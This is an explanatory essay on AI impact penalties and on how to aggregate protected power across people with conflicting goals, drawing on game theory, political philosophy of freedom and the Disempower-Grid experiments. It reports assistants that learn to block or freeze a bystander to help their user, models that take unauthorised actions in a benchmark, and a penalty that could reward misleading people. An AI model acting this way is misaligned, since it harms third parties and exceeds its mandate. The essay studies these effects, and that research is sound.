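# Aggregating protected power across many agents with conflicting goals

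## Impact penalties and whose abilities they protect

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when the system changes what it or anyone else can still achieve in its surroundings. It is meant to limit side effects, the damage a system does because its instructions cover only its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this aim with two household chores. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, even though its reward depends only on arriving quickly. A robot making an omelette should break the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs. A penalty lets the robot weigh the damage against the reward, so it can go round the vase, which takes only a moment longer, and still break the eggs, which the omelette requires.

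The first impact penalties protected a single AI system's own future options. Later proposals extend the protection to people. But people compete for tools, rooms, money and time, so an action that preserves one person's ability to reach their goals may reduce another's. A designer then has to decide whose losses count, whether to add them together, and if so, how.

### Reward, value and three early methods

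The methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step the system takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy's value function gives the total reward the system can expect from a given state onwards if it follows that policy. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy achieves the highest value from every state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

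A reward can be defined for any goal, even one that nobody has assigned. The optimal value for that reward measures how well an agent (a person or program that acts towards goals) could do at the goal if it tried. This is called the agent's attainable value for that goal. Attainable value across many possible goals is a measure of the agent's power.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on this quantity and named it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies the task reward R and a list of auxiliary goals, numbered by i. For each possible action, the acting AI (the system whose behaviour the penalty governs) compares its attainable value for every auxiliary goal after that action with its attainable value after doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

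$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) \;=\; R(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The fraction is the average change in attainable value divided by the average level under inaction, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change it. The number λ sets how much task reward the AI should give up to avoid a given change. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 0.6 and 0.4 if the AI waits and 0.5 and 0.6 if it pushes a crate aside. The average change is 0.15 and the average level under inaction is 0.5, so the fraction is 0.3. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, pushing the crate reduces the AI's reward by about 0.2. Pushing the crate makes the second goal easier to achieve, but this still adds to the penalty because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

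Turner and colleagues were concerned that designers who misstate a reward might correct it only after the AI has destroyed something the corrected task needs. Designers can't know in advance what that task will be, but damage tends to hinder many goals at once, as a broken factory machine hinders production of everything it could have made. An AI that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary auxiliary goals will therefore usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their tests on small grid environments, five such goals, drawn at random, were enough.

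Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, is how much less easily the AI can reach each state of the environment than it could from a baseline situation, averaged over all states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) introduced the future-task method, which gives the AI a bonus for how well it could complete a randomly chosen later task from its current state. The bonus counts performance only up to the level the AI would have reached by following a default course, such as doing nothing. In environments without chance events, the two methods create the same incentives.

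Relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one formula, which Krakovna and colleagues set out in the 2018 paper:

$$\text{deviation} \;=\; \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and x runs over what the paper calls sources of value: states for relative reachability, auxiliary goals for AUP. Each source x has weight w, and the function f determines whether the penalty counts only losses or all changes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed these methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and found that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. They described an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI has reason to prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Somebody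 has to build a notion of better and worse into V, and when a change affects many people, what is better for one may be worse for another.

### From the AI's own options to other people's

In all three methods, the attainable values are the acting AI's own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that earlier penalties considered only the AI's own future abilities. The 2020 paper on future tasks gives an example. If a human is about to eat some food, any later task of the AI's that involves the food will become impossible, so an AI with a bonus for its own future options has a reason to take the food away. The comparison with a default course is meant to remove that reason by filtering out tasks that were going to become impossible anyway, but the calculation does not include the human's interest in eating.

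Protecting the AI's own abilities also protects other people to some degree, because much damage, such as a broken vase, affects everyone. In one of Turner and colleagues' test environments, a human paces across the AI's path, and a collision removes the human from the grid. The AI can then no longer reach any state that contains the human, so the penalty rises. This gives the AI the same kind of reason to avoid the human as it has to avoid breaking a vase. For accidents like these, the AI's loss is a usable proxy for everyone's loss.

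The proxy fails when the AI gains what others lose. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose plan ends with it still holding a screwdriver. That may suit the robot, but everyone else who needs the screwdriver loses the use of it. Relative reachability gives almost no penalty here, since the robot can put the screwdriver back at any time. AUP's formula implies that it does no better. Once the robot holds the screwdriver, doing nothing means keeping it, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Returning the screwdriver slightly lowers the robot's attainable value for every auxiliary goal that needs one, so the resulting small penalty, if anything, discourages the robot from giving it back.

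The general formula can be repaired because it doesn't require the sources of value to be the AI's. If x ranges over people and V is what each of them can attain by their own actions, those people become the penalty's protected agents. Klassen and colleagues applied this idea to planning systems, which search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They defined a harmful side effect as a goal that another agent could reach before the plan but not after it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues applied the idea to learning systems by adding other agents' expected returns to the AI's reward, an approach known as considerate reinforcement learning.

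Letting x range over people instead of randomly drawn auxiliary goals changes what the symbols mean. Equal weights on auxiliary goals are a convenience that few people would dispute. With people, w sets how much each person counts, and f sets whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. These are moral decisions, and a designer makes them even by keeping the defaults.

### What later work has done with the penalties

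Researchers published the original methods between 2018 and 2021 and tested them mostly in toy environments. Later researchers borrowed parts of them for other purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the comparison with one step of inaction in an agent meant to behave considerately. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's sum of differences from a default action but apply it to scores from a panel of overseers.

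Most practical systems today are language models that act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly dealt with these systems' side effects at evaluation time, by checking what a finished model does. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model took an action the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong recipient. The share was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. This benchmark judges actions by whether they were authorised, but an assistant can stay within its permissions and still narrow what other people can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce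 meeting rooms. Each booking may be proper, but the manager's colleagues find it increasingly hard to arrange their own work.

Some recent work builds other people's prospects into the system's decisions. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained networks in a small simulated world where people ask for water. A learned measure scores each action by the harm it does to a recipient and by the chances of helping that it leaves open. A veto then removes actions that score below a threshold whenever a better one is available. When an action affects several recipients, only the lowest of their scores counts. Taking the lowest score is an aggregation rule, a function that turns many people's values into one number. If Balogh had used the average, a bad result for one recipient could have been offset by good results for the others.

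### Scarcity, and the need for a rule

The choice of rule matters because, when resources are scarce, the AI often cannot do its task without harming someone. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck on its way to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. If it drives straight to the factory, it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. A plan that uses the cleaning lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain. This plan is much better than the first, but the beaver still cannot reach the wood.

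Making the penalty heavier doesn't solve the problem either. A larger λ increases the penalty for every loss in the same proportion, whoever bears it, and past some point the AI stops doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the AI never went to its goal once λ exceeded 1, because reaching it ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. A rule that forbids all losses to anyone also stops the AI from doing its job wherever every useful action makes somebody lose something. For the AI to be useful in those situations, the designer needs a way to rank outcomes in which different people lose different amounts.

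Welfare economics has studied how to rank outcomes that affect many people since at least 1938, when the economist Abram Bergson set out the social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the welfare of everyone affected. One such function adds up everyone's welfare, and another considers only the person who is worst off. The rules that AI researchers use to combine attainable values copy these functions, with two differences. First, they combine abilities rather than welfare, and a person may be able to do many things and still be miserable. Second, a social welfare function usually depends on where people end up, while an impact penalty depends on how far the AI has moved them from a baseline.

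In this example, an AI must rearrange a workshop shared by three people, A, B and C. Each has a list of jobs they may want to do there. The numbers are invented and give each person's chance of finishing a random job from their own list.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Plan 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Plan 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Plan 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

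All three plans complete the AI's task equally well, so the task reward doesn't favor any of them. A penalty on the AI's own abilities doesn't either, if the AI can work equally well in each layout. Doing nothing harms nobody but leaves the task undone. Plan 1 helps A and B but sets back C, who had the least to begin with. Plan 2 doubles C's chances but greatly reduces A's. Plan 3 changes little, with B losing 0.05 and C gaining 0.04.

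Different aggregation rules, each with reasonable arguments for it, will lead to different plans. The choice depends heavily on whether 0.10 counts as the same amount for everyone, since it is half of C's chances under inaction and an eighth of A's. The table also rests on the assumption that each person has a definite chance of finishing a job, which may not hold if all three want the same bench on the same afternoon.

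## Measuring what one agent can attain when others want the same thing

The workshop table gave A a 0.80 chance of finishing a job if the AI does nothing. That number assumes something about B and C. If they reach the bench first, A's chance is lower, and if they stay at home it is higher. In symbols, the value of a state s to agent i depends on i's own policy, π_i, and on everyone else's policies, π_−i. Attainable value is the best that i can do against some particular behaviour by the others:

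$$V_i(s;\pi_{-i}) \;=\; \max_{\pi_i} V_i(s;\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Attainable value depends only on the state when there is one agent, because there is no π_−i. With several agents, the designer has to specify what the others do before any agent's attainable value is well defined.

### Two people and one key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their considerate agents in a grid world where anyone using the factory needs its only key. A smaller version shows the difficulty. Two people, A and B, want the same workroom for the day, and its only key hangs outside. Each can come early or late. Whoever arrives first takes the key, and if they arrive together, they toss a coin for it. Having the room is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0.

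Suppose the designer measures A's ability on the assumption that B comes late. A can come early and get the room for certain, so A's attainable value is 1. The same calculation for B also gives 1. The measured total is 2, though only one of them can have the room. Other assumptions give other totals:

| Assumption about the other person | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comes late | 1 | 1 | 2 |
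| Wants the room one day in four, and comes early only then | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Wants the room and acts in their own interest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wants to keep the first person out, and jams the lock overnight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None: the designer measures A and B as a pair | – | – | 1 |

In the first row, the other person's policy is fixed, as it is in the work of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. In their main set-up, the AI finishes its task before anyone else moves, and the others then follow their existing habits. The AI needs only a set of possible value functions and a probability for each, and doesn't need to know who the others are or what actions they can take. A value function may represent a person, one of several things a person might want, or a group. In another version everyone acts at once, but the others' policies are still fixed, so for the AI they are part of how the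 environment behaves.

Assuming a fixed policy can exaggerate harm, because real people adapt. If the AI moves the key to a shelf round the corner, someone who only ever looks on the hook loses the room, but most people would search for the key. A fixed policy can also hide harm. If the AI installs a better machine in the room and B starts coming early to use it, A's chance of getting the room falls from 1 to 0.5, but a calculation that assumes B keeps the old habit shows no change. Separately, the method can double count. It adds up value functions without checking that the returns they predict are possible together, so if the designer estimated each person's value function separately, all of them can include the return from using the same key.

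The second row averages the other person's behaviour over what they might want. If A comes early, A gets the room on the three days in four when B is late. On the fourth day they toss a coin, so A's chance is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, average over other people's possible goals in this way when they measure how well one person can attain a goal. Averaging suits a designer who doesn't know what people want. The result is too high when A and B want the room on the same day, as they might before a deadline, because both then come early and each has a chance of 0.5. If they have agreed to take turns, it is too low.

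The third row uses an assumption from game theory, that others respond in their own interest. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In the key game, coming early is better for each person whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both come early and each has an even chance. The measured total now equals the number of people who can have the room. But this approach assumes that people know each other's aims and reason well, and many games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose instead that each person grabs for the key or holds back. A person who grabs alone gets 1, a person who holds back gets 0, and if both grab, they fight and each gets −1. In one equilibrium A grabs and B holds back, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, each grabs half the time and gets 0 on average. A's attainable value is 1 in the first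 equilibrium and 0 in the other two, and the design of the room doesn't determine which applies.

A more cautious designer could treat the others as adversaries and measure what A can guarantee whatever B does. If B can only come early or late, a hostile B comes early, as a selfish B would. But a hostile B could also do things a selfish B wouldn't, such as jamming the lock even though B loses the room too. A can then guarantee nothing. This approach is sensible for planning security but a poor basis for an impact penalty, because a value of zero can't fall. If the acting AI takes the key, neither A nor B loses anything by this measure. And because A's guaranteed value depends on what B could do, an AI could raise it by locking B up.

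Finally, the designer can measure what A and B could achieve together. They can put either A or B in the room, but not both, so the best total is 1 and the key counts only once. A joint measure also covers things that neither could do alone, such as moving a heavy table. However, it assumes that people cooperate, and it leaves out who gets what. The pair's total is 1 whether they take turns with the key or A keeps it for good.

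### Cohen's locked room

Political philosophers know this counting problem from a case in G. A. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room whose only exit is a locked door. Any of them could pick up the single key from the floor and open the door, but it will let only one person out before it shuts for good. Nobody tries, so each of the ten is free to leave without anyone standing in the way. But they are not free to leave as a group, because each person's freedom depends on the other nine not using theirs. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, since any one of them might escape by opening a small business, but there is room for only a few to do so.

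If a designer measures the ten people one at a time, assuming the others stay put, the total is 10, even though only one can actually get out. For an impact penalty, this matters most when the number of people who can get out changes. Suppose the door originally let everyone through, and an AI then replaced it with Cohen's door. Each person could still leave if the others stayed, so the measured total would remain 10 and the AI would not be penalized for trapping nine people. It would also get no credit for putting the old door back.

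One response, from Kramer (2003), keeps freedom individual but argues that nobody can know whether a person was free to do something without knowing how others would have acted if she had tried. Even though the other nine all sat still, she was free to leave only if they would have let her go rather than rushed for the key as soon as she moved. In the terms used here, Kramer requires the others' policies to include how they would react, not just what they actually did.

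Republican theories of freedom, by contrast, hold that a person is unfree when others have unchecked power over them. This supports counting each prisoner as unfree, because the others could take the only way out, whether or not they intend to. As with the adversarial measure, other people's good intentions make no difference.

### POWER in games with several players

Stavrianos and Turner (2021) wrote the dependence on others into the definition of power itself, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. Capital letters mark POWER as a technical term for an agent's attainable value averaged over the goals it might have. To extend this to several agents they use a Bayesian game, in which players may be unsure what the others want. Each player i first receives a type, t_i, which settles their goal. All players know the joint distribution from which the types come. The players then choose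 their actions at the same time and independently, and each receives a reward r_i that depends on their own type and on everybody's actions, a. A strategy σ_i gives player i's action for each type, with some randomness if the player wants it, and σ is the full set of strategies. The definition has two parts:

$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big] \qquad\quad \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

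The quantity f_i is the reward player i expects from one action, given their own type, the others' probable types and how the others behave given those types. POWER is the expected reward from player i's best action for each of their types, averaged over those types, with the others' strategies held fixed. Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. A member's POWER is greatest if the teammates do whatever that member asks, least if they sabotage the member, and somewhere in between if everyone pursues their own idea of a good project.

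The result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. For any set of strategies σ in such a game,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \;\ge\; c,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. Chess between two beginners shows why the sum can be larger than c. Either of them could win by playing the best replies to the other's bad moves, so both have the power to win, although only one of them will.

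The proof compares each player's POWER with their expected reward. A player's best action yields at least as much as the mixture of actions their strategy prescribes, so POWER is never less than expected reward. Because the game is constant-sum, the players' expected rewards add up to c. The sum of POWER is therefore at least c, and it exceeds c by the total reward that players forgo by not playing best responses. If nobody forgoes anything, everyone is playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

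The key game is constant-sum with c = 1, since exactly one person gets the room. Each player has a single type here, because both always want it. A's reward comes first in each cell:

| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| A early | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| A late | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If both come late, either could have had the room for certain by coming early. Each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2, the same as when measuring them one at a time. If A comes early and B late, A's POWER is 1. B gets nothing but could have had an even chance by coming early, so B's POWER is 0.5 and the sum is 1.5. The extra 0.5 is the chance B gave up by coming late, which counts in both A's POWER and B's. If both come early, neither has given anything up, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the sum is 1.

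When A switches from late to early while B stays late, A's POWER doesn't change, because it was already calculated using A's best action. B's POWER falls from 1 to 0.5. Stavrianos grants that it seems odd at first for players' collective POWER to shrink as they improve. He attributes this to good players leaving fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

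Suppose the AI incurs an impact penalty for any fall in the sum of POWER. At equilibrium, transferring power from one person to the other doesn't change this sum. If the AI gives A the key permanently, A's POWER rises to 1 and B's falls to 0, but the sum is still 1 and the AI incurs no penalty. Away from equilibrium, the sum depends on how badly people play. If both usually come late and the AI tells A that the building opens at seven, the sum falls from 2 to 1.5, so the AI is penalized for sharing a useful fact. Convincing two early risers that the building opens at noon raises the sum from 1 to 2, so an AI rewarded for increases would have a reason to mislead them. The penalty does apply to outright destruction, because jamming the lock leaves nothing to share and lowers c to 0.

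The theorem covers fewer cases than its Bayesian form suggests. If A and B draw their goals independently, A's reward must equal c minus B's reward for every goal B might draw, which is possible only if A's reward never varies with A's goal. The goals can vary only if they are linked, so that B wants the opposite of whatever A wants. But the reason for averaging over goals was that nobody knows what people will want. The game also lasts only one round, whereas an acting AI changes its surroundings step by step. Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games with many steps.

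For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that the sum of POWER equals the sum of what each could get in the best case. That requires the players to coordinate. Suppose two colleagues each get 2 if they meet in the large room, 1 if they meet in the small room and 0 if they miss each other. If both habitually go to the small room, neither gains by going to the large one alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, half of the best case, even though their interests are the same. Most people's goals are neither identical nor opposed. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, offers the hypothesis that identical and opposed rewards are the two ends of a more general relationship, in which power becomes scarcer as goals diverge. If this is right, a sum of individual powers will be most misleading among people who want the same scarce things.

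### Whether freedom has a total

The dispute over adding up freedom is older than any of these measures. *Aggregation and Distribution of Freedom* (Gray, 1990) contrasts two positions. On the variable-sum view, social arrangements can raise or lower the overall level of freedom, and in general they should raise it. On the zero-sum view, one person's freedom always comes at another's expense, so the total never changes and people can only distribute it fairly.

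In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the political philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that the total amount of liberty is constant, which he calls the Law of Conservation of Liberty. He holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible. Being free to act means possessing the physical things the action requires, or being able to possess them if one chose to act. Two people can't both possess the same thing at the same time, so they can't both be free to perform the same fully specified action. In Steiner's example, Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete in the 1990 men's singles at Wimbledon, but they could not both have been free to win.

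New possessions don't change the total either. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review of the book, explains the law with an example in which people gain the freedom to brew beer and keep it in their refrigerators. Each bottle makes its owner free to fetch it and the neighbour unfree to do so. For Steiner, the gain and the loss cancel out.

In the main objection, the reviewer considers conceding a match instead of winning one. Becker and McEnroe could not both concede the same match, but neither intended to concede, and neither did anything to stop the other from conceding. By Steiner's own definition of unfreedom, each was therefore free to concede, so two people had a freedom that only one of them could use. The same is true of Cohen's prisoners, and of A and B when both come late. Steiner avoids this double count by treating only freedoms that people can exercise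 together as real freedoms, which makes his total constant by definition. In Stavrianos's theorem, the total is constant only when rewards have a fixed sum and everyone plays a best response.

Ian Carter has done the most to develop Steiner's idea that freedom can be measured. Carter (2007) notes that political philosophers have studied freedom, while social scientists have studied power and paid little attention to freedom. His book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) assesses how free a person is by the sets of actions they could perform in combination, given how likely other people are to prevent them. This accounts for conflicts among one person's own options, such as being unable to spend the same afternoon both in the workroom and at the beach. It doesn't by itself deal with conflicts between people, because the likelihood of interference still depends on what the others will do. People's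 total freedom, measured this way, also needn't stay constant. If a passer-by jams the workroom lock, A and B both lose the use of the room, and the passer-by needn't gain any new option.

If Steiner were right that the total amount of freedom is constant, a penalty on its loss would always be zero, and the designer could only consider how freedom is distributed. The reviewer finds the claim unconvincing but sees some merit in this focus on distribution. A constant total would also rule out the familiar argument that sacrificing some people's liberty is justified because it increases the total. If the total can vary, that argument remains available, and a penalty that adds up abilities relies on it whenever it lets one person's gain offset another's loss.

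In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Matt Zwolinski uses the abolition of slavery in the United States to question summing freedom across people. Abolition freed some 12 percent of the population, and surely made the country freer if anything could. But if freedom is simply the absence of interference, slave-owners lost some of theirs, since they could no longer control other people's labour and movements. To conclude that total freedom rose, we must either show, in a common unit, that the slaves gained more than the owners lost, or leave the power to own people out of the sum.

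## Experiments in which helping one person limits another

In the key game, both people want the same room. Even when two people have quite different aims, an AI that helps one can set the other back, because they still share corridors, doorways and equipment. Yang and colleagues studied this in a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised. In their setup, an AI assistant helps one person, the user, while another, the bystander, works in the same space. The assistant's objective does not include the bystander.

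An assistant that doesn't know the user's goal can avoid guessing it wrongly by trying to increase the user's general ability to influence what happens. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, gives caregiving as a reason for this approach, since a carer may want to improve a patient's autonomy in general instead of helping with one task. The experiments test whether such an assistant is also safe for everyone else.

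### Measuring what the bystander loses

The paper measures influence by empowerment, which is the amount of information a person's actions carry about where things will stand a few steps later. For person i in state s,

$$E_i(s;\pi_A) \;=\; I\big(A^i_{0:H-1};\,S_H \mid S_0=s\big)$$

A^i is the person's actions over the next H steps, S_H is the state after those steps, and π_A is the assistant's policy. I is mutual information, the number of bits the actions reveal about the resulting state. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step leads to a different cell. The step then reveals 2 bits about where the bystander ends up. If boxes block two of the directions, two of the four steps leave the bystander standing still, and the mutual information drops to 1.5 bits. With boxes on all sides it is 0, because the bystander stays in place whichever step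 they choose.

Empowerment in its original form, from 2005, was the most information a person's actions could carry if the person chose them to maximize it. Yang and colleagues use the information carried by the way people actually behave, which they call effective empowerment. They then add it up over time, discounting later steps by γ, and compare two assistants in the same surroundings:

$$J_i(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_i(S_t;\pi_A)\Big] \qquad\quad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

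The assistant learns a policy that maximizes J for the user. D_B is how much lower the bystander's total is with this assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. If D_B is positive, the learned assistant has disempowered the bystander.

This measure detects some losses that relative reachability doesn't. If a person's door opens only when the assistant chooses to open it, the person can still get to the next room, so reachability may not change. But the person's own actions no longer determine whether they get there, so their empowerment falls.

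### When trade-offs add up to a loss

The paper's theorem starts from single actions. A local trade-off action raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U over what the reference assistant would give, and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Both numbers must be greater than zero. Write H(s) for the set of such actions in state s, and d(s) for how often the learned assistant visits s, with later visits discounted. The excess of trade-off actions is then

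$$\eta=\sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(H(s)\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(H(s)\mid s)\big]_+$$

The bracket is the extra probability with which the learned assistant chooses a trade-off action, counted as zero if the reference assistant chooses one more often. Finally, ε_out is an upper limit on whatever the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions. The theorem is that

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\varepsilon_{\text{out}}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;D_B>0$$

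If the learned assistant makes three more trade-off moves than the reference after discounting, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 from each, the total loss is at least 0.6. If the bystander gains no more than 0.5 from everything else, it has a net loss. The most concrete case is a bottleneck that the assistant controls, such as an only hallway that it can block with a box, which can cut the bystander off from half the map in one move.

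This is mostly bookkeeping, and a designer can't use it to predict which assistants will choose such moves. The product ηδ_B is also a poor estimate of the size of the harm. Suppose the assistant keeps a hallway shut that a randomly moving assistant would eventually reopen. The long-run loss then appears at every step the hallway stays shut, so adding up the steps counts much of it several times.

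The name "trade-off" can also mislead, because the definition compares the user's gain with the reference assistant's average result, not with the best result available without harm. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant pushes a box and shuts the bystander in a hallway. This helps the user, who would have done equally well if the assistant had stepped aside. The push counts as a trade-off action even though nobody had to give anything up. The assistant made it because its objective did not favor the harmless move.

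### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often this happens. It is a set of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, then receive a new goal elsewhere. Neither person's reward depends on the other's. Both follow shortest paths computed by a standard planning algorithm, and neither can walk through a box. The assistant learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training, in episodes of 50 steps.

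The main experiment uses 5-by-5 grids, with 100 generated layouts in each of four conditions that differ in what the assistant can do. The assistant either maximizes the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, or knows the user's goal and maximizes the chance that the user will reach it. It disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on the condition and the objective. Changing only the objective, with the layouts held fixed, changed the rate a great deal, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether the bystander is disempowered.

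The assistant did its harm in several ways. It blocked the bystander's path, narrowed a passage, left the bystander trapped or, where it had the power, froze the bystander on the spot. The first version of the paper followed four kinds of assistant through example layouts:

| Assistant | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes and pulls | Move boxes next to it in either direction | It pushed a box across the hallway exit and never pulled it back |
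| Pushes only | Push boxes next to it, sometimes irreversibly | The user gained less than with the first assistant, and the bystander lost about as much |
| Has no body | Move any box on the grid to a free neighbouring cell | The bystander lost empowerment, though the assistant couldn't stand in anyone's way |
| Has no body and can freeze | Also stop the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

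The fourth assistant's only reward was the user's empowerment, and it learned to freeze the bystander, presumably because a bystander who can't move can't get in the user's way. The more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had.

The rates of harm didn't rise steadily with the assistant's capability, and the first two rows of the table suggest why. An assistant that can pull as well as push can undo a blockage, and taking away its ability to pull reduced the help to the user without sparing the bystander. An assistant with no body can rearrange the whole grid, but it never blocks a corridor by standing in it. Extra abilities add both harmless and harmful ways of helping, and the objective determines which the assistant uses. The freezing assistant is an example of an extra ability used harmfully under the wrong objective. Yang and colleagues conclude that with the right objective,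 a more capable assistant could help the user with less harm to others.

The percentages depend on how the researchers built the layouts. The program that generates them finds a starting cell where the user can be trapped, puts boxes beside it and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore starts with much to gain, while the bystander has a clear path that can be blocked. The range of 27% to 96% shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one map, but it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would cause it.

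The program that estimates empowerment also departs from the definition, which takes into account how the assistant, the user and the bystander will actually behave. The program simulates three steps, trying each possible first action for the bystander and choosing every other move at random, including the assistant's. It then records the bystander's final position. This method can detect a box that the assistant has left in a doorway. But if the assistant follows the bystander and blocks each new move, the program accounts only for the assistant's current position, because it simulates the assistant's later moves as random.

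The people in these worlds also follow fixed policies, which can exaggerate or hide harm, as with the workroom key. A randomly moving assistant also pushes boxes, so a comparison with an assistant that stays still could give different rates.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant care about both people. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, first proposed by other researchers for teams of cooperating agents, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the two totals with equal weights:

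$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\big(J_U(\pi_A)+J_B(\pi_A)\big)$$

They tested it on 110 variations of one map, made by moving the goals and a key that a person had to collect before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway stopped the assistant from pushing the box across the hallway.

In 52% of those 106 layouts, the assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment. In the other 48%, it made no statistically significant difference. An appendix to the first version reverses the two groups, reporting gains in 51 layouts and none in 55, so the share with gains may be 48%. The changes were small, with empowerment ending about 2% above its level with a random assistant where the bystander gained and about 0.6% below it elsewhere. The joint objective helped mostly by preventing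 the loss that the user-only assistant caused. The researchers had not expected it to work this well.

Across the 106 layouts, the user collected significantly less reward when the assistant pursued the joint objective than when it served the user alone, and the bystander collected significantly more. In the layout that the paper shows in detail, the user still did better than with a random assistant, so the joint objective reduced the assistant's help but didn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a defect. A customer who buys a personal assistant may think so, but an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to keep a hallway open for others may suit the household better.

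The experiment doesn't show how much empowerment the user had to lose for the bystander to be protected. In the hallway example, the assistant could have spared the bystander without any loss to the user, and even a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment would have led it to choose the harmless move. Equal weights also make the assistant give up some of the user's empowerment whenever the bystander gains even slightly more. The paper mentions an objective with an adjustable weight, J_U + λJ_B, but reports results only for λ = 1. Runs with smaller weights would distinguish the harm that the assistant can avoid without reducing the user's empowerment from the harm that it can avoid only by reducing it.

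Adding more bystanders also makes the method harder to use, because the assistant can only calculate a person's empowerment if it knows what actions that person can take. This is easy on a grid where everyone moves in the same way, but in a hospital ward the assistant would have to know what every patient and visitor can do.

### Agents with unrelated goals

In Disempower-Grid, the bystander loses power because an assistant is helping someone else. Three years earlier, in *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied a simpler case, asking whether one human and one AI, each pursuing its own goals, would compete for power even if those goals were unrelated.

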